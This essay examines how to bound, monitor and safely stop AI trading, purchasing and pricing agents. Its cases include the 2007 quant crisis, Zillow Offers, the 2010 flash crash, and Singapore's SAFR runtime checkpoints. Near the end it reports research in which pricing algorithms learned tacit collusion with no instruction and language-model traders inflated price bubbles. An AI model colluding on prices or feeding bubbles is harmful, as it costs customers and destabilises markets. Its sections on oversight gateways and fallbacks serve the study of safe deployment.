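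Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after mortgage losses. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses. Friday's rebound supports this account, since prices would probably not have recovered so fast if the strategy had stopped working for good. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative because they had no access to the funds' records.

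The same strategy had come through August 1998 with little damage. Russia defaulted on its government bonds on 17 August, and four days later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million in one day. The simulated strategy gained about 1% on each of those days. Its worst daily loss that month was 1.62%, and it gained 6.59% the next day. An agent that stopped for every bond-market crisis would therefore have stopped unnecessarily in 1998.

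### What could have warned the funds

In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for earlier signs in about 805 million share trades from July to September 2007. The clearest was price impact, meaning how far a trade moves the price. By 26 July, eight trading days before the first heavy loss, their measure was 1.5 times its level on 2 July. On their formula, a $5,000 trade now moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had at the start of the month. (The second comparison sounds more dramatic because the formula uses the logarithm of the trade's size.)

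Other signs were weaker. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange rose well above normal in the week of 23 July. Portfolios of cheap shares, which many quantitative funds held, had drifted down since the start of July, but Khandani and Lo accept that such a drift is unremarkable by itself. A version of the strategy that traded every five minutes made money on Friday 3 August but lost money on Monday 6 August, a day before the daily version's first large loss.

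Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs Asset Management's view that "it is not clear that there were any obvious early warning signs". They already knew which week they had to explain when they chose what to measure, and they did not count false alarms. Price impact also jumped in August 1998, so a fund that used it as an alarm might have stopped then too, while the strategy was still profitable. In July 2007, price impact would have given the fund a useful reason to trade less, but weak evidence that the fund had already left its domain.

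### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business, Zillow Offers, that bought, renovated and resold homes. On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to take over.

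On Zillow Group's earnings call (2021), the chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. Zillow had tested its forecasting on historical data and in simulations, and aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. Instead, its margin swung from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5–7% in the fourth. The forecasts were wrong in both directions, by much more than the models had allowed for as possible. Barton said the company could have blamed freak events, adjusted the models and carried on, but that it would be naive to expect no more such events.

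Zillow was already outside its own target range in the second quarter, when the error happened to be profitable. It then bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company cited a backlog of renovations and a lack of capacity. By 1 November, Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

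A limit on forecast errors in either direction might have paused the buying a quarter earlier. The rule would have been unpopular, since it would have stopped the business just after a good result.

### Language-model agents in rising and falling markets

Zillow and the funds of 2007 used conventional models. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents the longest test of language-model trading agents. Its test framework, FINSABER, runs the agents on US stock market data from 2004 to 2024. It selects stocks by several methods, each of which produced between 63 and 91 different companies, including some that were later delisted.

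Li and colleagues tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell. They classed a calendar year as rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20% and as falling if it lost at least 20%. They compared Sharpe ratios, which measure return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio in rising years | Sharpe ratio in falling years | Average yearly return on randomly chosen shares |
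|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 | 6.7% |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 | 4.5% |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 | −0.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious when the market rose and too bold when it fell. The claim about rising markets is better supported, because very few calendar years since 2004 have seen a fall of 20%, with 2008 the clear case. They also write that FinAgent halved buy-and-hold's shortfall in falling markets, but by their own figures it did slightly worse than buy-and-hold. The agents ran on models from the time of GPT-4o (2024), and newer models may behave differently.

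If these results are right, a narrower ODD would not fix either agent's poor performance. A principal could forbid FinAgent to trade in falling markets, but FinAgent also trailed buy-and-hold in rising ones.

Earlier tests had shown much better results because they were short and covered few shares. The FinMem paper covered five companies over six months, and reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla while the shares fell by 20.5%. When Li and colleagues repeated the Tesla test over the same months, FinMem gained 19.9% with one model and 5.3% with another. Such tests often use famous companies like Tesla and Amazon, which are famous partly because their shares had done well.

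Live tests have produced more favourable but less conclusive results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran agents on live prices for Bitcoin, Ether and shares such as Tesla and BioMarin. The agents often beat buy-and-hold, but none did best on every asset. One gained 39.7% on Ether in one configuration and lost money on Bitcoin. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which had models manage whole portfolios on live data, found that scores on standard language-model tests were poor predictors of trading skill. Agents of this kind are only a few years old, so no live test can yet cover as many regimes as a 20-year backtest.

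### Why a model's memory spoils a backtest

Suppose a firm takes a model trained on text up to 2024 and tests it on the market of September 2008. The test software hides every later price and headline, but the model's training text includes many accounts of the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and it may sell bank shares because of them. The backtest would then measure the model's recall of 2008, which won't help it in the next crisis.

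Hiding company names and dates in test data helps only if the model can't recognise the events from other details. The safest test uses data from after the model's training ended, but that period is short and restarts whenever the firm switches to a newer model. With daily returns, a lost edge can take about a year to detect, so a firm that changes models every six months may never have enough such data.

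Li and colleagues could not rule out such leakage. They argue that it would have favoured the language models, which still did worse than simpler strategies. This is a fair defence of their ranking, but it does not help a firm whose own agent did well in a backtest, because leakage may have inflated that result.

### Signals other than market prices

An ODD can also set limits on signals from the agent's own business.

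| Signal | What the software compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors | The agent's forecasts with what happened | A six-month forecast takes six months to check |
| Fill quality | The price of each trade with the market price when the agent sent the order | The signal disappears when the agent stops trading |
| Inventory | Purchases with sales | A backlog may have other causes, such as a shortage of builders |
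| Customer behaviour | The share of offers that customers accept with the usual share | A competitor's prices can change it too |
| Disagreement between models | Forecasts from models built in different ways | Models with similar data can be wrong together |

Customer behaviour can give a warning before forecast errors do. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. If that share had jumped while Zillow's pricing method stayed the same, the most likely reason would have been that its offers were too high. Zillow could have seen the jump within weeks, without waiting to resell the homes.

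Disagreement between models would probably not have helped much in 2007. Khandani and Lo point out that many funds used the same commercial risk models and looked for patterns in the same historical data. Their models would have agreed with one another, and this similarity added to the danger.

### A rule with two thresholds

For the share-execution agent, fill quality is the most useful addition, because every order gives the agent new evidence. The cost ratio is the average cost of its last 20 orders divided by the cost the fund manager's model predicted for them. An order's cost is the gap between the price paid and the market price when the agent sent the order.

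The ODD already sets limits on volatility, spreads and the age of prices, and these become the thresholds for stopping. The manager adds a limit on the cost ratio and a lower threshold for most signals. All the figures are invented.

| Signal | Reduce order size at | Stop at |
|---|---|---|
| Price swings in the past half hour, relative to usual | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Gap between the best buying and selling prices | 0.12% | 0.2% |
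| Cost ratio | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Age of the latest price | No lower threshold | More than one second |

The software responds to the worst signal rather than to an average of the signals, because calm prices could offset bad fills in an average, as they might have in August 2007. If any signal reaches its lower threshold, the software cuts the largest permitted order from €50,000 to €5,000. If any signal reaches its upper threshold, the software blocks new orders.

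Suppose the agent normally sends 20 orders an hour of about €10,000 each. One afternoon goes like this:

| Time | Price swings | Price gap | Cost ratio | Largest order allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1.1 times | 0.06% | 1.0 | €50,000 |
| 13:00 | 1.2 times | 0.08% | 1.7 | €5,000 |
| 14:00 | 1.3 times | 0.10% | 2.1 | €5,000 |
| 15:00 | 1.6 times | 0.14% | 2.7 | None |

With price statistics alone, the agent would have traded at full size until 15:00 and would not have stopped even then.

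The cost ratio will sometimes exceed the lower threshold of 1.5 by chance. If the expected cost of an order is 0.03% and individual orders have a standard deviation of 0.03%, the average of 20 orders has a standard deviation of 0.03% / √20, or about 0.0067%. The ratio then exceeds 1.5 by chance in about one check in 80, or roughly once every two weeks if the software checks every hour. It would almost never reach the upper threshold of 2.5 this way. Real costs are less regular than this, so the manager should set both thresholds by replaying past orders.

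Reducing size saves very little directly. Between 13:00 and 15:00 the agent buys at most €200,000 of shares instead of €400,000. If each order costs 0.03% more than predicted, the smaller orders save about €60. If the shares rise by 1% before the agent can buy the rest, the delay costs €2,000. The middle step is there because bad fills may be the first sign of something worse, and by trading in small amounts the agent keeps collecting evidence about its fills that it would not get if it stopped.

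The cost model has to account for order size, because small orders usually cost less and the ratio would otherwise improve as soon as the agent reduced its order size. The software should restore full size only after every signal has stayed below its lower threshold for an hour, so that the agent doesn't switch back and forth between full and reduced size. After a stop, a person should decide when the agent may start again.

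## What an agent should do when it leaves its domain

A robotaxi that leaves its domain can usually park, and its situation will be much the same an hour later. When an economic agent stops, its positions keep changing in value, its contracts still fall due and its customers are left waiting for answers. If the agent at the Stockholm café had stopped for a week, the bread would have gone stale and the suppliers would still have sent their bills. After Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, it still had to complete the purchases it had already agreed to.

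An agent that stops therefore keeps whatever it holds at that moment. Suppose the portfolio manager asks the share-execution agent to sell €1 million of one company's shares and buy €1 million of another's. The software stops the agent after it has sold €800,000 and bought €300,000. The fund now has €500,000 in cash that the manager wanted in shares. If the market then rises by 2%, the fund misses a gain of €10,000.

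The pump manufacturer's agent might stop because the steel index has moved by 12% in a month. At that point the agent has €60,000 of orders outstanding, the factory has four days' supply of bearings, and a supplier is waiting to hear whether it may deliver late.

### Six candidate safe states

A firm can choose one of six responses or combine several. Hedging means taking a new position that gains when the existing one loses. For the purchasing agent, closing a position means reselling stock that the factory doesn't need. The execution agent holds nothing of its own, so closing a position means completing or reversing the switch between the two companies.

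| Response | Risk it removes | Risk it creates for the pump manufacturer | Risk it creates for the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new business | New commitments in untested conditions | The factory runs out of bearings | The switch stays half finished |
| Cancel open orders | Old orders that go through at outdated prices | Cancellation fees and later delivery | Some orders fill before the cancellation arrives |
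| Hedge | Most of the loss from a general price move | A fixed-price steel contract loses money if prices fall back | Index futures may not move in line with the shares |
| Close gradually | Exposure, a little at a time | Surplus steel may lose value before it sells | Prices may move further before the switch is complete |
| Close at once | All the exposure | A dealer pays far less than the steel cost | Large orders push prices against the fund |
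| Hand over to a person | Further decisions by an agent outside its domain | Suppliers wait while a buyer reads the file | The market moves while a trader catches up |

Refusing new business and cancelling open orders are usually the best first steps, because they are quick and add no new positions. The kill function that RTS 6 requires does the cancelling. But a firm should check the open orders before cancelling them all, because if the agent has a short position, one of them may be the order to buy the shares back.

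To hedge or close a position, the firm has to trade in the conditions its agent was not designed for. The execution agent's domain also excludes derivatives and any trade the agent initiates itself, so the agent can't buy index futures to cover the missing €500,000. SAE and ISO deal with the same problem by letting a car drive briefly outside its domain during the fallback. A fund could give a separate program a narrow mandate to hedge, or leave hedging to a person.

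### How fast to close a position

Closing quickly costs more, while closing slowly leaves the principal exposed for longer. Suppose the fund's strategy agent, the one whose lost edge took a year to detect, holds shares worth X = €1 million when volatility doubles to σ = 2% a day. If the fund sells at an even pace over T days, it still holds X(1 − t/T) after t days. Adding up the variance of the remaining holding over the whole sale gives σ²X²T/3, so the standard deviation of the gain or loss along the way is

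σX√(T/3)

Assume also that selling everything in one day would push the price down enough to cost 0.2%, and that this cost is inversely proportional to the time taken.

| Time taken to sell | Cost of pushing the price down | Typical gain or loss while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | €34,000 | €2,800 |
| One day | €2,000 | €11,500 |
| Five days | €400 | €25,800 |

A manager who gave equal weight to a euro of cost and a euro of standard deviation would sell over about half a day. If buyers were scarce and the cost were ten times higher, the same manager would take a little over two days. The best speed therefore depends on how many buyers are left, which is hard to know after an agent leaves its domain. The Office of Financial Research's *Discussion Topic* (2014) warns that a severe price drop can reduce liquidity, because large losses force some traders to hoard their cash, so closing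 a position at once may be most expensive when a firm most wants to do it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American investors and trading firms used most of these responses within half an hour. Major share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% in minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of the report that sets out the sequence of events.

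At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier programme, the company had combined manual trading with several algorithms and taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

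High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. Together they seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts, and at 2:41 they began to sell. Their trading raised the volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. By then the outstanding offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

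At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The algorithm went on selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after 2:45, mostly into a rising market. This suggests the recovery depended on buyers coming back rather than on the seller stopping, although a single episode can't prove that the pause brought them back.

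The pause in E-Mini trading did not prevent a separate crisis in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their software to pause when prices moved past a threshold, which is a fallback triggered by a condition limit. Several firms said afterwards that they had feared a catastrophic event their strategies were not designed to handle. After assessing the risks, some offered worse prices or traded less, and a significant number withdrew completely.

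Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, then triggered sales when there were few buyers. Some shares sold for a penny because the only offers to buy were placeholder quotes that nobody had meant to trade on. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled these trades, but not sales at half the earlier price. By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to normal.

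Pausing was reasonable for each firm alone. The regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may hardly affect the market, but that a liquidity crisis can develop if many withdraw at once. Giovanni Cespa and Xavier Vives, whose work IESE Business School (2026) summarises, put less weight on the selling algorithm. They argue that no single event fully explains the crash and that the market lost its ability to absorb a sudden surge of orders.

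A fund can't stop other firms from withdrawing, but it can avoid a fallback that assumes they will stay. If the fallback has to sell, it should set a minimum price. An order with a floor 10% below the last normal price would not have sold anything for a penny, but it might not have been filled, so the fund also has to be able to hold the position for a while.

### Handing over to a person

Handing over leaves the positions where they are and gives the decision to someone who has just been interrupted. For agents that rely on a human fallback, Hsu and colleagues propose measuring the handover itself. They would record:

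- whether the agent asks for help at the right moments
- how long the person takes to acknowledge the request
- how long it takes before the person is competently in control
- what information reaches them, and whether the system preserves the state of its work
- what the agent does during the delay.

A trader can acknowledge an alarm long before being ready to take control. They might click on it after two minutes but need 20 to understand the half-finished switch. The typical price move grows with the square root of the delay. With a volatility of 2% a day and a trading day of 510 minutes, the €500,000 gap would typically gain or lose about €600 in two minutes and €2,000 in 20. The fund can absorb a loss of that size. But on 6 May 2010, E-Mini prices fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and a 5% move on €500,000 is €25,000. A trader who got an alarm at 2:41 that day and needed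 five minutes to take control would have done so only after the price had hit its low.

The questions that firms had to answer before resuming that afternoon are a good guide to what a handover message should contain. MarketWatch lists whether the price data were wrong, how the moves had affected the firm's position limits and its profit for the day, whether an exchange might cancel one side of a trade, and whether the firm's systems could handle the volume. The execution agent's message should also list the unfilled part of each order and any order still open at a broker. The purchasing agent's message should give the buyer delivery dates, days of stock left and any supplier's message that awaits a reply.

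People also become worse at taking over as they get used to an agent that works. Hsu and colleagues conclude that someone who monitors a competent system tends to become slow and disengaged, and to approve proposals by reflex. They draw on Bainbridge's analysis of the supervisor's role, experiments on complacency with automation, and studies of drivers asked to take back control of a car. If the execution agent needs help only twice a year, its supervisor practises taking over only on those two days, both of them difficult. The fund manager could run unannounced drills, but Hsu and colleagues leave open whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

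Even an attentive person can be overwhelmed. Some firms that returned to manual trading on 6 May could follow only a subset of their securities because volume had risen almost tenfold.

### When an automatic fallback is better

Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that acts without human approval but has a well-designed, tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person. Testers should check that the system halts dangerous actions, limits the damage, preserves important data, reverses changes where it can and recovers fully. They should also test the safe state when data are missing or out of date, a tool has failed, or the person the system expects to notify is slow to respond.

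An automatic fallback is fast and isn't subject to lapses of attention, but it can respond only to situations its designers foresaw. The automatic pauses of 6 May apparently worked as intended and still contributed to the second crisis. Testing one firm's fallback in an otherwise normal market would not have revealed the problem.

The sensible division depends on how quickly waiting becomes expensive and how hard each response is to undo. For the execution agent, software could take the urgent steps and leave the expensive ones to a trader:

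1. A program outside the agent refuses new orders and cancels the open ones.
2. It asks all three brokers which orders filled before the cancellation arrived, and works out what remains of the switch.
3. If the gap exceeds €250,000, a separate hedging program buys index futures to cover it. The program does nothing if prices are stale or the gap between buying and selling prices is too wide.
4. A trader receives the summary and decides whether to complete the switch, reverse it or wait.

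The purchasing agent can rely more on people, because an hour's delay seldom matters. Its software could block new orders, leave existing ones alone and notify a buyer. The buyer may be away for a long weekend, so the manufacturer could also approve a few small orders for critical bearings in advance, with a maximum price for each. The factory would then keep running without the agent having to judge the steel market.

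### Checks on each action before it takes effect

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper with banks and technology firms called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR. It places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Fintech News Singapore describes checks on the agent's identity, the authority delegated to it, the institution's controls and its risk thresholds. If the execution agent proposed an order of €8,000 at a time when its limit had fallen to €5,000, the process would look roughly like this:

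1. **Identity.** The software compares the agent with its entry in a registry. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that this check comes before all the others.
2. **Delegated authority.** The software confirms that the portfolio manager's instructions cover the order.
3. **Institutional policy.** It checks the order against a repository of the firm's rules, which can draw on internal policies, regulations and product rules. Here it would confirm that the share and the broker are on the permitted lists.
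4. **Risk threshold.** It compares €8,000 with the current limit of €5,000 and finds that the order is too large.
5. **Disposition.** A "disposition engine" chooses one of four outcomes. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed while flagging it for monitoring. In this case it would deny the order or escalate it.
6. **Record.** The software adds the proposal, the rules it applied and the outcome to a log that reveals any tampering.

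A firm can have the agent submit a record to a checkpoint before each action, or use a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway is probably better for containing an agent that has left its domain, because it doesn't rely on a malfunctioning agent to report its own plans.

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future ones. *Singapore* (2026), by the law firm Charltons Quantum, still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. It argues that MAS's earlier AI frameworks also began as voluntary work with industry and now shape MAS's conversations with the firms it supervises.

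These checks stop an agent from making its position worse, but they run only when the agent proposes an action. If the execution agent stops responding halfway through its switch, no check runs and the €500,000 gap remains. The firm therefore needs a separate monitor that starts the fallback when a condition goes outside its limit. Escalation depends on the same busy or inattentive people as any other handover.

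The rules can block the fallback. If the repository denies every order while volatility is above its limit, it will deny the futures orders that would close the fund's gap. The firm therefore needs an exception for orders that reduce exposure. To apply it, the software has to calculate exposure before and after each order, because buying futures reduces risk for a fund that holds too few shares but increases it for a fund that holds too many.

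## The argument from reflexivity

All the limits so far treat the market much as a car treats fog, as something that arrives from outside. One argument against ODDs for economic agents denies that they can. It has three premises:

1. An ODD needs conditions that do not depend much on the agent's own behaviour.
2. Market conditions depend on what participants believe and do.
3. An economic agent is a participant.

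It follows that deploying the agent changes the conditions, so a domain written beforehand describes a market that no longer exists.

Roads largely meet the requirement in the first premise, but markets may not. The share-execution agent has to stop when price swings reach twice their usual size, and its own orders contribute to those swings. If the software recalculates the usual size every month from recent prices, the agent's effect on prices also raises the boundary at which it has to stop.

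The argument has a gap, though, because the first premise rules out only strong dependence on the agent, while the other two establish only that some dependence exists. The degree of dependence varies with the agent's size, how others respond to it, and how many similar agents are trading.

### Soros, Lucas and Goodhart

Reflexivity is the dependence of market conditions on traders' beliefs and actions. The investor George Soros made the term well known. In his account, people try to understand their situation (the cognitive function) and to change it (the manipulative function). Two feedback loops connect these functions, as Davis (2013) explains in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*. Suppose many purchasing agents forecast a steel shortage and buy early. Their orders empty the warehouses and make steel scarce, so they next forecast an even worse shortage. Soros (2014), in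 *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle*, concludes that economists cannot find universal laws like those of Newtonian physics.

The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people may respond by acting differently. Suppose the pump manufacturer's suppliers used to deliver within five weeks because human buyers complained about anything slower, but the agent accepts any delivery within eight weeks. Once the suppliers notice, they may serve it last, without meaning any harm, and the old delivery records would no longer predict its delivery times. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) applies the critique to regulators who use AI. Even if the software learned something useful from a past financial crisis, acting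 on the lesson would change the environment it had learned from.

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 observation by Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. For example, if the purchasing agent ranks suppliers by how often they deliver on time, suppliers can improve their scores by promising later dates.

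The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law both describe relationships that break down, the first when people adapt to a new rule and the second when a measure becomes a target. Reflexivity requires only that people act on their beliefs, and it can also make a belief come true. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the standard example, MacKenzie and Millo's study of the Black–Scholes–Merton option pricing formula. The formula "made itself true" because traders changed their behaviour to fit it. A market that matches an agent's forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts would have been right without the agent.

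### When the loop settles down

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can allow for its own effect and still come true (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Let ŷ be a published forecast between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows, also between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line R(ŷ) = ŷ, and a forecast at that point comes true.

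This proves that such a forecast exists, but not that anyone will find it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what firms usually do when their data shift, which is to retrain the model. Let θ be the model's settings, ℓ the loss (a measure of its error), and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Each retraining chooses

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z comes from D(θ_t)

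A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three quantities are:

- ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data can move when the model's settings move by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best settings. A high γ holds the model in place.
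- β, the smoothness of the loss, is how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. A high β lets a small change in the data push the model a long way.

The model changes by at most β/γ for each unit of change in the data, and the data change by at most ε for each unit of change in the model. If εβ/γ is below 1, each change in the model leads to a smaller one, and the changes shrink toward zero.

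Suppose the pump manufacturer also has a selling agent that prices seal kits. Each month the agent forecasts its rivals' average price by minimising squared error on last month's data, then charges that price. The best forecast under squared error is the average, which moves by €1 when the data move by €1, so γ/β is 1. The sensitivity ε is the amount by which rivals change their price when the agent changes its own by €1. In the first case below, rivals charge €50 plus half the agent's price. In the second, they charge €20 less than 1.2 times the agent's price. A forecast of €100 would be stable in both cases, but the agent starts at €80.

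| Month | Agent's price if ε = 0.5 | Agent's price if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €80.00 | €80.00 |
| 2 | €90.00 | €76.00 |
| 3 | €95.00 | €71.20 |
| 4 | €97.50 | €65.44 |
| 5 | €98.75 | €58.53 |

Each month, the distance from €100 halves in the first case and grows by a fifth in the second, where the agent's attempts to forecast accurately start a price war.

The guarantee no longer holds once ε reaches γ/β, and retraining can then fail, though it need not. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, where the data jump suddenly at a certain setting, the model flips between 1 and 0 for ever. The guarantee also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which may not be true if the manufacturer's rivals are retraining models of their own. A stable model can also be a poor one. The agent's forecast is correct at €100 even if the firm would earn more at €90. *Revisiting the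 Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be well calibrated to the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest possible loss on them.

Even so, the theorem weakens the first premise. The conditions in an ODD may depend on the agent, as long as they settle while it is running and the firm measures them then. The manufacturer could estimate ε by adding €2 to the price of its kits for a few weeks and recording what its rivals do. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to this search for an equilibrium and calls for institutions to stay continuously engaged instead. For an ODD, that would mean measuring the conditions again after every change of model, which the firm already has a reason to do because of the expiry date.

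### How far one agent moves a price

For shares, an empirical rule gives the size of the effect. Under the square-root law of price impact,

I = c × σ × √(Q / V)

where I is the average price move that accompanies an order of total size Q, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the daily volatility and c is a number close to 1. The share-execution agent may trade up to €2 million a day. In a share with a daily volume of €200 million and a volatility of 2%, that is 1% of the volume. With c = 1, the order moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%.

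Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested the law in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, using the records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Across 2,299 samples of liquid shares, the exponent averaged 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root, and most of the variation between shares was consistent with chance. The average c was 0.84, which would reduce the 0.2% to about 0.17%.

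*The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence from the same exchange that the trading itself moves the price. This addresses the objection that traders buy on good news, which would have raised the price anyway.

A move of 0.2% is hard to detect when prices typically move by 2% a day. The fund would need about 400 such orders, on separate days, before the average move was two standard errors from zero. For most purposes, a small agent can treat the market as unaffected by its own trades.

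### A hundred agents that trade alike

Suppose a hundred funds use the same agent, and one morning they all buy the same share. Each stays within its limit of €2 million, but together they buy €200 million, a normal day's volume. The law then gives a price move of 2% × √1 = 2%, as much as the price usually moves in a day.

The orders can be added together because the market responds to their net total. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, studied about 7.7 million orders by institutional investors in American shares between 2007 and 2010. Orders for the same share on the same day moved its price roughly in proportion to the square root of their net total, regardless of how many investors placed them. This relationship fitted well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Above that range the measured effect levelled off, so the 2% figure is an extrapolation.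 Ten agents together buying 10% of the volume would still be within the range and would move the price by about 0.6%.

Because of the square root, a hundred funds trading together move the price by 2%, not the 20% that a hundred separate moves of 0.2% would add up to. But that is still ten times the move each fund planned for. The cost ratio from the two-threshold rule would detect this. If price impact is the whole cost of an order, seven agents trading alike would push the ratio above 2.5, because √7 is about 2.6. All seven would then stop at roughly the same moment, which is how buyers disappeared in the flash crash of May 2010.

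Funds can act alike without coordinating. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute much of the American stock market crash of October 1987 to portfolio insurance, a strategy that used simple computer rules to sell shares once prices fell below a set level. The first sales pushed prices down and triggered more. Similar models also worsened the losses of August 2007. With newer AI, Aldasoro and colleagues expect similarity to come from shared datasets, similar optimisation methods and a few dominant suppliers of models.

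Agents do not have to be identical to have a large effect. Suppose each of n agents either buys or sells 1% of the day's volume, with even odds, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. The typical size of the net order is then √(n + n(n − 1)ρ) per cent of the volume. For a hundred agents, the square-root law gives:

| Correlation between agents (ρ) | Typical net order, as a share of daily volume | Price move |
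|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 2.0% |

Most of the increase comes at low correlations. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the effect, though it would be hard to notice in the records of any two funds.

### Bubbles among language-model traders

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, put language models in simulated markets to see what prices would result. In most markets, 20 copies of one model traded one stock for 20 rounds. Each copy started with four shares and 100 units of cash, which earned 5% interest a round. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 a round, and at the end the experimenters bought back every share for 14 each. The instructions told the agents that a share was worth exactly 14 at all times.

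The average price across all the markets still rose well above 14 and then fell back. Ouyang and Sui also ran mixed markets with 12 copies each of two models. The table shows the typical gap (root mean square) between the price and 14 for six of the 14 models, calculated from their results.

| Model | Gap in markets with one model | Gap in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.7 | 10.0 |
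| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Less than 0.1 | 1.4 |

The bubbles grew through a loop like the one Soros describes. After a price rise, the agents forecast further rises and bid for more shares. When bids exceeded offers, the price tended to rise in the next round, which seemed to confirm the forecasts. During bubbles, the agents more often wrote plans to buy overpriced shares and resell them later.

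Agents that act alike amplify whatever tendency their model has, which does not always cause a bubble. Twenty copies of DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly. A shared prompt can also amplify a tendency. Bubbles grew when Ouyang and Sui told every agent to chase trends, and shrank under some prompts that pointed the agents back to the share's true value.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may trade differently. The simulation had no human traders. It also banned short selling, so an agent that recognised a bubble could sell only the shares it already held, which probably made bubbles easier to sustain.

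### Collusion between pricing agents

Pricing agents can shape each other's conditions even when there are only two of them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing sellers, each with its own learning algorithm. In every round each algorithm chose one of 15 prices, and it learned by trial and error which price paid best after any given pair of earlier prices. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The measure of collusion was

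Δ = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C)

where π is the average profit per seller, π_C the profit under normal competition and π_M the profit if the two acted as a monopoly. Δ averaged about 85% in the main setting. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

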